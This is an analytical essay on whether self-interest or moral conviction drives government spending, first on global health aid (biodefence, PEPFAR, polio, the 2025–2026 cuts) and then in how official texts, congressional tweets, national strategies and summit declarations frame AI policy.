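Labonté and Gagnon interpreted these findings using three explanations that David Fidler had proposed for the rise of health in foreign policy. "Revolution" means health has become an overriding goal of foreign policy and removed the distinction between high and low politics. "Remediation" means the old ranking of goals survives, and health has risen only because disease threatens states' security and wealth. "Regression" means health gets more attention because public health efforts have failed and the problems are getting worse.

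Revolution and remediation predict different behaviour. If there had been a revolution, governments would fund work on heart disease in distant countries, even though heart disease there does not endanger their own populations. Under remediation, they would concentrate on diseases that cross borders and lose interest when a crisis passed. Regression is compatible with remediation, since worsening epidemics would make a self-interested government pay attention.

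Labonté and Gagnon largely accepted remediation. They cited Feldbaum and Michaud, who expected governments to keep neglecting health issues with no clear link to economic, foreign policy or security interests, no matter how strong the scientific evidence was.

Fidler (2005) was more hesitant. In *Health as Foreign Policy*, he compared a different set of three views. He rejected the idea that states now pursued health for its own sake, because they had stood by while AIDS spread through Africa. He was tempted by the view that health was merely another instrument of power, but preferred a middle position in which science limits what politics can do. For example, governments have to break the chain of transmission to stop an airborne virus, whatever their ideology.

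Fidler's reasons for the middle position don't explain very convincingly how states behave. The CIA predicted in 1987 that AIDS would have a severe impact on sub-Saharan Africa over the following decade, but governments largely ignored such warnings until the end of the 1990s. Fidler concluded that foreign policy without epidemiology harms both foreign policy and health. That is a good criticism of what governments did, but it doesn't show that they were pursuing anything other than power, if rather short-sightedly. His other reason was that he was reluctant to strip health of its moral content, which is also a view about what foreign policy should be. The events he describes fit remediation fairly well.

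Unlike Labonté and Gagnon, Fidler counts international cooperation on economic matters as low politics, and he says that health used to belong to "really low politics". On his definition, the influenza dispute could be a conflict between two low-politics issues, trade and health, and would then be little evidence of whether high politics prevails. Self-interest would still have obstructed health, so "self-interest" describes the finding more reliably than "high politics".

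### What the documents can show about decisions

Neither of Labonté and Gagnon's research questions was about why governments spend money, and their method could not have shown why. They searched for major statements in English through a WHO programme, meetings, bibliographies and Google. This favoured governments that had chosen to write about health and foreign policy. The United States had one of the largest health aid programmes, PEPFAR, but none of the nine documents was an American policy statement.

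The researchers read each text several times, made notes and searched for key words. They had chosen the six frames in advance, drawing on Labonté's earlier work, and did not claim that the list was complete or that the frames were distinct. A researcher who starts with a fixed list can easily overlook a motive that isn't on it, such as a desire for international prestige. They did not count how often each frame appeared or give extra weight to more authoritative documents.

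The researchers based their claims about what governments did mostly on academic literature, in a review they called "non-systematic but rigorous". They had no measure of spending to compare with each government's arguments. Another search of the literature might have found more cases like maternal health, in which self-interest explained little.

The study is therefore good evidence of which arguments governments thought worth publishing, but weaker evidence of what decided their policies. Labonté and Gagnon chose cases such as the influenza dispute as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often self-interest prevails. They called their findings initial and thought the policies were too new to show a firm trend. A study of government statements about AI that used the same method would have the same limits.

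### Interviews with the people involved

Gagnon and Labonté (2013), in *Understanding how and why health is integrated into foreign policy*, investigated how the British government produced *Health is Global*. They interviewed fourteen people directly involved, seven from government and seven from outside it. Most said that protecting Britain from health threats was the main motive. One summarised the priority as "first it's UK", but also mentioned longer-term benefits from working with other countries.

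Some interview participants thought Britain wanted to be seen as a leader in global health, a motive that had no frame of its own in the earlier study. One suggested the government might have hoped to improve its image after the invasion of Iraq, but did not know how much this had mattered. Another thought Gordon Brown, the prime minister who launched the strategy, supported global health out of personal conviction and not mainly for foreign policy reasons.

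Departments also wanted different things. The Department for International Development put reducing poverty first, whereas the Department of Health was responsible for supporting the British pharmaceutical industry within government. A participant in one dispute recalled that development officials refused to support priorities aimed at making Britain richer. The departments eventually compromised on the disputed chapter and shortened it. Arms exports caused another dispute. The published strategy called for a binding arms trade treaty that would not affect "legitimate, responsible defence exports", but did not define them, and one interviewee thought this avoided the issue. Someone from outside government remembered having to fight hard to get human rights and health equity included at all.

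These interviews support the earlier conclusion about self-interest, but they are not an independent test of it. The same two researchers wrote both articles and used Fidler's categories in both, and the interviews had finished by March 2010, five months before the first article appeared. None of the politicians who approved the strategy took part, despite repeated requests, so the evidence about ministers' motives is second-hand.

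The evidence that Brazil is an exception should also be treated with caution. *Global health diplomacy*, the doctoral thesis behind the British study, attributed Brazil's development cooperation to international solidarity and the belief that health is a human right. But only six of its twenty interviews covered Brazil, Norway and Switzerland, so the contrast between Brazil and the two European countries relies heavily on documents and earlier research.

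Chile seems closer to the general pattern. *Chile's role in global health diplomacy*, a review of published research, found that some articles described health as a right or a global public good, but found no evidence that Chilean politics had broadly accepted or implemented either idea. Chile had also complied with patent rules in trade agreements that compromised its own public health commitments.

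The same review includes an objection to explaining policy by interests at all. Constructivists, who study how ideas shape international politics, argue that a state's interests depend on how its leaders understand their situation. If Brazilian officials regard the right to health as part of what Brazil stands for, they may see defending it abroad as a national interest. Researchers would then have trouble classifying Brazil's motive as strategic or ethical.

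### Should health campaigners use security arguments?

If self-interest decides most policy, people who want more money for health have a reason to present disease as a security threat. In *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?*, Elbe (2006) warned that this could harm the people they wanted to help. Security language might attract attention and money for AIDS, but it could move the response from civil society to military and intelligence organisations with the power to override patients' civil liberties. States might prioritise their elites and armed forces, whom they consider essential to security. Describing AIDS as an overwhelming threat could also undermine efforts to make society see it as an ordinary illness. Elbe thought that campaigners faced a dilemma that securitization theory could not resolve.

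In *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics*, Selgelid and Enemark also worried about rights, because governments that treat a disease as a security matter may suspend them. They warned that the word "security" would lose its force if people used it too loosely.

William Aldis objected in 2008 that "health security" means different things to different governments. As Gagnon and Labonté summarise his argument, policymakers in rich countries use the term for protecting their own populations from outside threats, whereas those in developing countries and the United Nations use it for public health more broadly. This matters because the Oslo ministers came from both groups of countries. Fidler (2011) notes in *Assessing the Foreign Policy and Global Health Initiative* that their initiative used "global health security" to connect health with foreign policy. An ambiguous phrase can help governments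 agree on a declaration, but they may disagree again over how to spend money. A rich country may want to spend it on containing outbreaks before they reach its borders, and a poor one on clean water and clinics that would prevent them.

Labonté and Gagnon shared many of these worries but thought security arguments could still be useful, because they appeal to a wider range of politicians than human rights alone. If these arguments persuade a government to expand public health services, it may later treat those services as ordinary policy. A participant in the British strategy described something similar as "piggybacking". Academics who talked about diseases that might kill millions were suddenly sitting in cabinet committees with generals, where they could ask for research funding. Møgedal and Alveberg (2010), in *Can Foreign Policy Make a Difference to Health?*, also believed that a shared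 interest in health could create alliances between countries, but that such a policy could succeed only if it mainly aimed to improve public health and governments monitored whether it did.

The British case gives this defence only limited support. Health experts gained access to powerful officials, but the departments settled on a somewhat narrower definition of health, focused mainly on health security. The strategy brought little new money. Health security was one of the few areas to get any, including funds for the Health Protection Agency to do more work abroad.

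Governments whose interest in health is based on security may also lose that interest when the threat fades. Fidler, in *Rise and Fall of Global Health as a Foreign Policy Issue*, describes health's place in foreign policy as unstable because governments put aims such as national security and economic power first. He thought its importance was already declining. *Global health diplomacy* was more optimistic in 2012, pointing to the number of governments interested in national health strategies. Both could be right, since a government can keep publishing strategies while spending less on health abroad.

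## Where the money for global health went

Spending is better evidence of motive than published strategies, but only if researchers measure a state's interests separately from its budget. Feldbaum and Michaud used funding to gauge states' interest in a health issue, and also argued that those interests decide which issues get money. This is circular, because any well-funded disease will seem to confirm the argument. A proper test would measure interest in some other way, such as by whether a disease can spread to the donor's population or how much the recipient matters to the donor's security. It would also measure need.

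### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores reached American politicians and news organisations. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007) lists yearly federal spending on biological threats, including military programmes. The total was $1.33 billion in the 2001 financial year, which ended days before doctors diagnosed the first case, and $4.97 billion the year after. By 2005 it was $9.51 billion, although $2.47 billion of that was for Project BioShield, a fund for buying vaccines and drugs over several years. The health department's part of the budget rose from $324 million to $2.98 billion in a single year.

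Natural infections did not become nine times as deadly that year, so the increase must have come mainly from fear of another attack. The government's purchases also suggest that it wanted to protect Americans in particular. Most of the money paid for drugs, protective equipment, disease surveillance and better-prepared hospitals. Less than 2% went to stopping states or terrorists from acquiring biological weapons, which would have protected people in other countries too. This spending pattern isn't conclusive, since diplomacy and inspections may cost less than vaccines.

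Much of the spending also served ordinary public health. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) puts civilian biodefence budgets from 2001 to 2014 at $78.8 billion in total. Only 18% went to programmes solely for biodefence, such as research on anthrax and smallpox vaccines. The rest went to programmes with wider uses, such as basic research on infection and preparing hospitals for any kind of disaster. Sell and Watson counted a programme's whole budget if at least one major element concerned biodefence, so their total overstates what the government spent because of bioterrorism.

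Scientists disagreed about whether biodefence spending helped or hurt other research. In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists complained that the National Institutes of Health had diverted money from research on common diseases to research on pathogens likely to be used as weapons. The institutes' director, Elias Zerhouni, and their head of infectious disease research, Anthony Fauci, rejected the charge, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. One assessment of the dispute suggested that biodefence spending had benefited other research, but the numbers were too "convoluted" to be sure. Even if it had, Congress provided the money for security, though the scientists who spent it may have cared more about ordinary infections.

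### Funding and the burden of disease

Health researchers often measure need in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. In *Tracking funding disparities in global health aid with machine learning*, Stürenburg, Forster and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 3.7 million aid projects from 2000 to 2022 by disease. They checked the results against 2,060 projects labelled by hand. They identified $332 billion of aid for particular diseases and compared each disease's share of that money with its share of the world's DALYs.

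| Disease group | Share of disease burden | Share of aid |
|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS and other sexually transmitted infections | 6% | 34% |
| Malaria and neglected tropical diseases | 5% | 12% |
| Nutritional deficiencies | 3% | 12% |
| Non-communicable diseases | 59.5% | 2.5% |

The figures for non-communicable diseases, such as heart disease and cancer, are what Feldbaum and Michaud would expect, since these illnesses don't spread to donors. The gap was similar when researchers compared aid with DALYs in poorer countries alone. A *Correction* (2017) to a study of aid for mental health puts aid in 2013 at $144 per DALY for HIV and well under $1 for non-communicable disease.

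Nutritional deficiencies don't fit so well, because hunger doesn't spread to donors either, yet it received four times its share of the money. Donors might fear that hunger will make countries unstable, but they could fear the same of countries with many sick workers. Cost may better explain some of the differences, because a few dollars' worth of food or a bed net can save a child, while heart disease and diabetes need years of care. But HIV also needs lifelong treatment, and it received more than any other disease. Stürenburg and colleagues warn against treating DALYs as a rule for how donors should spend, since donors may have good reasons to depart from it, such as controlling contagion.

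The amount of money a government seeks for a disease can depend little on how many people are currently ill. In November 2005, when the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed fewer than a hundred people, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for pandemic influenza. Katz and Singer (2007), in *Health and security in foreign policy*, attribute the interest in H5N1 to its similarities with the influenza of 1918 and to the economic damage that SARS had caused. As with biodefence, fear of a future catastrophe could justify the money on health grounds alone, since the 1918 pandemic killed tens of millions. Donors' motives are just as hard to identify in the case of COVID-19. Aid for respiratory infections and tuberculosis reached $25.3 billion in 2020, when donors' own citizens were also dying of COVID-19, and fell to $15.3 billion by 2022.

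Need seems to matter more once donors have chosen a disease. Stürenburg and colleagues ranked countries by HIV burden and by HIV aid per person, and found a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For malaria and neglected tropical diseases it was 0.78. *Association between Development Assistance for Health and Disease Burden*, which covered HIV, tuberculosis and malaria from 2005 to 2017, also found that donors allocated aid according to the level of disease. A government could therefore choose to fight HIV for strategic reasons and still let doctors decide which countries get the drugs.

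### Which countries received aid

Economists have studied which countries receive aid for longer than they have studied which diseases it goes to. In *Who Gives Foreign Aid to Whom and Why?*, Alberto Alesina and David Dollar (2000) analysed aid of all kinds from individual donor governments between 1970 and 1994. They used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, to compare the effects of poverty, democracy and openness to trade with those of colonial history and voting at the United Nations. A country one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between countries) above average in democracy received about 39% more aid, while a country one standard deviation above average in the length of its colonial past received about 87% more.

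In allocating aid, France favoured its former colonies, Japan favoured countries that voted with it at the UN, and the United States gave exceptional amounts to Egypt and Israel. The Nordic countries responded more to poverty. These are strong results for aid in general, but UN votes are an awkward measure of friendship because a government may vote with a donor in return for aid. Colonial ties are also ambiguous, since France could have been buying influence in its former colonies or could have felt responsible for them.

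Health aid looks different, at least in the American case. Gupta, Tsai and colleagues collected data on the health aid that US agencies planned to give 80 countries between 2009 and 2016. They measured strategic interest independently of funding, using each country's threat level in the Council on Foreign Relations' yearly survey of foreign policy experts. A threat was "critical" if it could endanger American territory, draw in American forces under a treaty or cut off strategic resources.

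The United States planned to give less health aid per person to countries that posed a security threat, the opposite of what we would expect if security determined health aid. After adjusting for the year, national income and other American aid, Gupta and colleagues found that countries posing a limited threat were due to get $2.26 less per person each year than countries posing none. The gap was $3.33 for significant threats and $3.81 (95% confidence interval $1.78 to $5.84) for critical ones. These differences are large, since average planned aid was about $4 per person.

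The study's weakness is that its regression did not adjust for how much disease each country had. HIV programmes account for much of American health aid, and the southern African countries with the worst epidemics were mostly unlikely to threaten the United States, so need alone could produce the pattern. Clinics are also harder to run in a war zone, and refusing to help hostile governments would lower aid to threatening countries for strategic rather than altruistic reasons. The critical group contained only six countries, and several departments, including Defense, had gaps in their data. The study is good evidence that American health aid did not simply follow security threats, but it can't show what determined the aid instead.

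Donors as a group have also shifted health aid away from the poorest countries. The Center for Global Development's *It's Time for Health Aid to Refocus on the Poorest Countries* reports that low-income countries received close to 70% of health aid in the early 2000s and now receive less than 40%. This fall is partly due to reclassification, since India and several other large countries rose out of the low-income group during those years and aid to them stopped counting toward the group's share.

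### PEPFAR and the security case for fighting AIDS

Around 2000, American officials began to describe AIDS as a danger to armies and governments. They reasoned that soldiers were young, mobile and likely to pay for sex, so the virus would spread faster among them than among civilians. As experienced officers and officials died, their states would weaken and perhaps fall into civil war. Youde writes in a Lowy Institute article that the US National Intelligence Council warned in 2000 that infectious diseases could weaken key states and their armed forces. The UN Security Council held a special session on AIDS the same year, its first on any health issue.

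When President Bush announced PEPFAR in January 2003, he asked Congress for $15 billion over five years. Sources disagree about why he did so. Katz and Singer say that projections of damage to workforces and data on infected soldiers led officials to treat AIDS as a security issue and then to create the programme. The Quincy Institute's *How Funding Cuts to U.S. Global Health Initiatives Undermines American Interests* attributes PEPFAR to Bush's religious and moral conviction that American money should save lives.

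A good deal of evidence supports the religious explanation. Evangelical Christians such as the preacher Franklin Graham had campaigned for AIDS funding and helped change the mind of Jesse Helms, a senior Republican senator who had long opposed it. Helms was the kind of gatekeeper whom Joshua Busby thinks a moral campaign must persuade. Katz and Singer, by contrast, show that the security warnings came before PEPFAR, but they do not show that Bush would have done less without them.

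PEPFAR's choice of countries helps to distinguish humanitarian from strategic motives. In 2002 the National Intelligence Council named five strategically important countries where it expected AIDS to spread: Nigeria, Ethiopia, Russia, India and China. PEPFAR's original fifteen focus countries included Nigeria and Ethiopia but none of the other three. Most of the rest were African countries with severe epidemics, such as Botswana, Namibia and Zambia, whose armies mattered little to the United States. Russia, India and China had much lower infection rates and more money of their own, which is a better reason to leave them out if the aim is to treat the sick than if it is to protect American security.

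However, religious motives were not always good for health. Congress at first required PEPFAR to spend a third of its prevention money on promoting abstinence before marriage and fidelity within it. After the programme had spent more than $1.4 billion on this, Lo, Lowe and Bendavid (2016) compared African countries that received the funding with others that did not, and found no associated change in sexual behaviour. Advocates' moral beliefs seem to have taken priority over preventing as many infections as possible.

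Researchers soon found problems with the security argument. Tony Barnett and Gwyn Prins (2006) traced widely repeated statistics about HIV in armies and found that many rested on little evidence. Whiteside, de Waal and Gebre-Tensae (2006) found that soldiers did not always have higher infection rates than civilians, partly because armies recruit many people too young to have caught the virus. Paul Spiegel and colleagues (2007) reviewed surveys from seven African countries affected by conflict and found no good evidence that war had increased infection. The states with the highest infection rates did not collapse, and Botswana, where roughly a quarter of adults had HIV, remained one of the most stable states in Africa. Treatment may have prevented some of the predicted damage, but the epidemic had been severe for years before most patients could get drugs.

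Congress nevertheless expanded the programme in 2008, authorising up to $48 billion over five years for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. If fear that AIDS would weaken foreign armies had been the main reason for PEPFAR, support should have declined as the evidence for that threat weakened. Perhaps few members of Congress had read the research. But by then supporters could also point to patients the programme had kept alive, and it had the backing of churches, neither of which depended on the security argument.

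In the following decade, former senators Tom Daschle and Bill Frist made a new strategic argument. They called for "strategic health diplomacy", meaning health aid that also serves American security. In a 2015 report for the Bipartisan Policy Center, they said that political instability and violence had fallen by 40% in PEPFAR countries since 2004 but by only 3% in comparable countries without the programme. They also found that people in PEPFAR countries had a better opinion of the United States.

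This comparison can't show that PEPFAR caused the improvement. American officials chose the countries and had reason to prefer governments that could run a large programme, so the chosen countries might have become more stable anyway. Some were recovering from wars that had just ended. Gupta and colleagues, who are sympathetic to health diplomacy, accept that direct evidence of causation "remains elusive". Even if the effect is real, it shows only that PEPFAR turned out to be useful to the United States. The report appeared twelve years after the programme began, so its findings cannot have been among Bush's reasons.

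### Polio eradication

The campaign to eradicate polio, which the World Health Organization and its partners began in 1988, received large sums even though there was little security argument for it. Katz and Singer say its donors wanted a public health victory and had an altruistic desire to reduce suffering and death. If so, polio is an exception to the neglect that Feldbaum and Michaud predicted for health issues with little security argument.

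Katz and Singer give no evidence of what donors were thinking, though, and self-interest could explain some of the money. A country without polio has to keep vaccinating its children as long as the virus circulates anywhere, so eradication could save it money. But governments could have enjoyed the same savings while leaving others to pay. Many of them more likely contributed because of persistent campaigning, especially by Rotary International, a network of service clubs that made polio its main cause.

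American foreign policy has both helped and harmed the campaign against polio. When northern Nigerian states banned polio vaccination in 2003, the disease spread to other countries. The National Academies' *Global Health and the Future Role of the United States* (2017) describes how American diplomats raised the ban on state visits to the Middle East and persuaded other governments to press Nigeria to resume vaccination. In Pakistan, the CIA ran a sham hepatitis B vaccination drive in 2011 while searching for Osama bin Laden. News of it increased distrust of vaccinators in one of the last countries with polio, and in 2014 the White House promised that the CIA would not use vaccination programmes again. The United States gave up little to help in Nigeria. In Pakistan, where security and health conflicted, it put security first, although officials may not have foreseen the harm.

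### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Recent cuts are a harder test of motives than the years of growth, because governments had to choose what to keep. In January 2025 President Donald Trump froze American foreign aid, and his administration then closed the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had managed most of it. Think Global Health (2025) reported an early estimate that health aid from all sources would fall by 21% that year and American funding by 67%. Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026) gives a smaller fall in total health aid of 12% in 2025 and a further 5% in 2026, leaving it about 16% below its 2024 level.

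Health aid that governments give directly to other countries is falling faster. The OECD's *The latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further* (2026) puts it at $17.6 billion in 2024 and projects a fall of 29–46% by 2026, to between $9.5 billion and $12.5 billion.

Britain made the largest cut in dollars in 2026, reducing health aid by 37%, or $891 million. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, had announced in February 2025 that Britain would lower its overall aid budget from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income to spend more on defence. Japan increased its health aid by 2%, and according to Think Global Health, its government wants to use global health as a tool of diplomacy. Both decisions fit the view that strategic interest comes first, though Japan's increase was only $32 million.

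The American cuts are harder to explain this way, because even a government concerned only with Americans' health would have had good reason to protect programmes that prevent pandemics abroad. Yet the Quincy Institute cites an estimate that the administration cut 90% of USAID's awards for pandemic influenza and other emerging threats. The OECD notes that poor countries, where the risk of outbreaks is highest, depend on outside funding for almost 80% of their spending on pandemic preparation.

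HIV programmes did somewhat better. KFF's *Donor Government Funding for HIV in Low- and Middle-Income Countries in 2025* reports that American HIV funding fell 31% in 2025, from $6.7 billion to $4.6 billion. Congress had kept funding at the earlier level, but the administration did not spend all of it. American funding for family planning fell much further. KFF's *Donor Government Funding for Global Family Planning Fell 43% in 2025* reports that the United States gave nearly $600 million in 2024, 43% of the $1.36 billion from all donor governments, and $24 million in 2025. Congress had funded family planning too, but the administration permanently cancelled more than $550 million of that money. Many of the president's supporters object to family planning aid on moral grounds because they associate it with abortion, so moral conviction can lead a state to end health programmes as well as start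 them.

In September 2025 the State Department published the America First Global Health Strategy, which justifies health aid by its contribution to American safety, strength and prosperity. This is a more openly strategic case than Bush made for PEPFAR, but KFF estimates that the strategy would reduce American support by $7.3 billion over five years compared with the previous five. The strategy also leaves out family planning.

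Programmes justified by national interest did not consistently survive better. HIV programmes had such a justification, but they also had religious supporters, millions of patients and support from both parties in Congress, and any of these could explain why they lost less than family planning. Pandemic preparation had perhaps the best strategic case and lost nearly all its awards. The comparison is rough because it uses shares of awards rather than dollars, and because officials cancelled many programmes so quickly that they may not have weighed the merits of each.

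The strategic explanation could still hold if what counts is the interest officials perceive, and they notice an epidemic only once it has started. Ebola offers some support for this. Zawya's *Spending cuts by G7 test the viability of cooperation* (2026) reports that the United States deployed $370 million in health and humanitarian aid to Africa's Great Lakes region and committed another $500 million to the Ebola response. Meanwhile, the OECD expected total health aid to fall by 47% in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and by 54% in Uganda, the two countries with the outbreak. But if perceived interest can change that quickly, researchers have to measure it before funding changes, or they will again be inferring the interest from the funding.

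## What official texts and speeches say about AI

Official texts are one way to measure the interest a government sees before it sets a budget. Researchers who study AI policy have mostly done this by counting themes and keywords. Their studies cover AI in general, including self-driving cars and weapons as well as frontier models, rather than budgets for safety research. The counts show which arguments officials use most, but not which ones determine government spending.

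### Threat and risk in American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed twenty-five American texts from government bodies, scientific and technical organisations, CNN and *The New York Times*. They labelled passages with thirty codes, each standing for a theme such as "adversary" or "regulation". They then counted how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together, and used the results to distinguish the language of threat from the languages of risk and ordinary politics.

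Only two of the texts used ordinary political language. One was a 2024 speech on AI and development by Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, who mentioned no enemy and nothing in need of protection. In the whole collection, the code "risk" occurred about three times as often as "threat" (1,135 times against 383), but it occurred together with "regulation" about nine times as often (66 times against 7). Writers who called AI a risk were therefore much more likely to discuss regulating it than those who called it a threat.

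The contrast is clearest between President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which told federal agencies how to manage the technology, and the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on AI, which was set up to advise the president and Congress. "Militarization" accounted for 1.60% of the codings in the order and 10.67% in the report. "Regulation" accounted for 20.32% in the order and 3.34% in the report. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also counted 696 references to China in the commission's report.

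They suggest that an institution's job shapes its language, since defence and security bodies mostly wrote about threats and executive departments mostly about risks. They also considered whether the president's politics mattered, because most threat-based documents dated from Donald Trump's first term and risk-based ones were more common under Biden. They found the evidence inconclusive. Trump's 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, for example, mostly used the language of risk.

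If the institutional explanation is right, the contrast is weak evidence about national priorities, because a commission on national security will write about armies and rivals whatever the president cares about. The Congressional Research Service's 2020 report *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* had a much higher share of "militarization" codings, at 43.7%, as its title would suggest.

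The choice of texts is a bigger problem. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells searched government websites for documents that discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They included some texts that complicated their argument, but such a search will mostly find documents about security. We therefore can't use the collection to estimate how often American officials justify AI policy on security grounds. The totals also combine texts ranging from long official reports to a one-sentence public statement, so they mainly reflect the longest documents.

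Coding the language of official texts can also miss what a government is doing. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on how they trained and tested them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells regard such duties as compatible with normal politics, since drug makers and airlines have similar ones. Yet Biden imposed the requirement, one of the order's strongest measures, under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The order itself contains very little military language.

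We also can't tell who will benefit from a policy just because it is described in the language of national security. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a state that fears biological attack and therefore makes AI companies limit what their models can do in biology. The state acts to protect itself, but it makes everyone else safer too. A rule requiring companies to guard their models against Chinese theft could have the same effect, because better security would also keep the models from terrorists.

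### Scientists and the protection of humanity

Scientists' statements mostly named humanity as the thing to protect. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists in Oxford, Beijing and Venice. The participants warned of catastrophic risks and asked states to cooperate in managing them, but they did not call for emergency powers. The 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, was more dramatic. Its signatories said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

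Even news articles that rejected the idea of extinction described lesser harms as risks to humanity. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, instead named the "free world" in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* and presented China as its rival. Project 2025, a programme that American conservative groups wrote for the next Republican president, was another exception and called for an end to American help for Chinese AI.

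The finding rests on only a few texts, three of them from one series of meetings. Chinese and American scientists could hardly sign a joint statement that named one of their countries as the one to protect and the other as the threat. They may have written about protecting humanity out of sincere concern, but they also had almost no other wording available. The statements are also better evidence of what scientists asked for than of what governments accepted.

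### What members of Congress posted

Congress provides a larger sample, but it ends three years before the release of ChatGPT. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected tweets about AI that members of Congress posted from 2017 to 2019, along with 4.9 million public tweets that used the hashtag "#AI" and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Schiff used keyword lists to identify three frames: ethics, innovation (growth, business and productivity) and competition (rivalry with China and Russia, and military uses of AI).

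Of the 1,477 congressional tweets, 413 used the ethics frame, 417 the innovation frame and 187 the competition frame. A tweet could use more than one frame, but most did not. Attention to ethics grew from almost nothing to about half of the congressional tweets on AI by the end of 2019, passing innovation. Competition grew from almost nothing to about a quarter.

Members of Congress used ethical language in their tweets more than twice as often as the language of rivalry and war, which suggests that security does not dominate American discussion of AI. The keyword lists missed some relevant tweets, but correcting for the error rates in Schiff's hand-checked sample would raise the counts only to about 230 for competition and about 465 for ethics.

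The figures conflict less with the broader claim that strategic interest dominates, because strategic interest includes wealth. Innovation and competition together appear in more tweets than ethics does. A legislator who promotes AI to create jobs at home is giving a strategic reason, even without mentioning China.

Schiff's ethics frame also covers more than ethics. Its keywords include words beginning with "safe" and "threat", as well as "harm" and "fear", so a tweet about the Chinese AI threat would count as both ethics and competition. The search terms for AI included self-driving cars, so a tweet in favour of safer cars would count as ethics too. The count isn't wrong for Schiff's purpose, which was to study social and ethical concerns in general. But the 413 tweets include an unknown number about security or ordinary product safety, so we can't treat them all as evidence of an ethical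 motive.

Schiff also tested whether the public influenced what Congress discussed. Members of Congress posted about 6.7 tweets on AI in an average week. When public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, they posted about 1.5 more in the same week, an increase of 22%. For the innovation frame alone, the increase was 20%. Schiff found no statistically significant effect for ethics or competition. Public tweeting changed very little after congressional tweets.

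Members of Congress may listen to the public on economic matters and rely on specialists for military ones. Schiff also suggests that they may hear only the messages they already agree with. The finding of "no effect" on ethics is less certain than it sounds. The estimated increase was 13%, but members posted only about two tweets a week with an ethics frame, too few for a precise estimate. The public may therefore have influenced Congress on ethics nearly as much as on innovation.

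The public in this study was also unusual, because people who use the hashtag "#AI" are often enthusiasts or work in the industry. Only about 5% of their tweets used the ethics frame, compared with 19% for innovation. A news event could also have prompted both groups to tweet in the same week. Schiff's results don't show whether ordinary voters could get Congress to fund safety research by demanding it. Nor do they show whether ethical arguments persuade politicians, which a later experiment with American state legislators tested more directly.

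### Strategies outside the United States

In *Talking AI into Being* (2022), Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. They found that all four governments described AI as an inevitable technology that would transform society and required national leadership in the face of international competition. The governments differed much more in the kind of society they said AI would bring.

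If all four governments appealed to competition, the appeal can't explain differences in what they spend. It may be a standard feature of strategy documents, which governments publish partly to attract investors and skilled workers. Germany and China could both write about the international race and still differ widely on how much to invest in safety.

In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), Jinghan Zeng argues that China's central government presented AI as a security matter to win over local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Anxiety about falling behind in technology and concern for the regime's survival made the argument easier to accept. Officials used security language to mobilise support for developing AI, so an increase in such language need not have meant more money for AI safety.

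European officials have presented ethics as an economic advantage. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI published guidelines that, as Schiff notes, described trustworthiness as the key to "responsible competitiveness". Trump's 2020 order also linked civil rights and privacy to public trust, and public trust to the adoption of AI. A keyword count would find both ethics and economics in these documents, but it couldn't show whether their writers wanted trustworthy AI because it would sell, or mentioned sales to win support for rules they valued anyway.

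Word counts also don't measure what happens after a government publishes a strategy. The 2026 study of AI securitization in the United States, the European Union and China found that American governance turned abstract threats into fairly ordinary administration. This finding suggests that how agencies carry out a policy may matter more for safety research than the strategy's most dramatic sentence.

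### Four summits

Since 2023, governments have also issued joint declarations on AI at a series of international summits. These declarations show what governments were willing to say together. A state's refusal to sign can be more informative than its signature, because signing a non-binding text commits it to little.

| Summit | United States | Britain | China | What the text offered on safety |
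|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Support for an international research network on frontier AI safety |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Support for safety institutes and cooperation on testing |
| Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Refused | Signed | Safety as one of several desirable qualities |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | No use of the word "safety"; support for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" |

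In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either deliberately or by accident. They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and promised to cooperate "for the good of all". They also mentioned human rights, health, economic growth and the needs of developing countries. The declaration names no hostile state, which was probably necessary to get both American and Chinese signatures. The signatories did not promise a specific amount of money, so a government could sign for any of these reasons without deciding which mattered most.

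The Seoul summit produced more specific language on safety from a smaller group of countries. Australia's industry department reproduces the texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of ten countries and the European Union supported creating or expanding safety institutes and research programmes, and gave innovation and inclusivity the same priority as safety. In a separate statement, ministers from twenty-seven countries and the EU described two severe risks: that a model could help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, and that it could evade human oversight.

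The ministers specified non-state actors, and so chose a danger that nearly every government could oppose without accusing another. China still signed neither Seoul text. Its absence might reflect rivalry, the guest list or a dispute over wording, and the documents don't show which.

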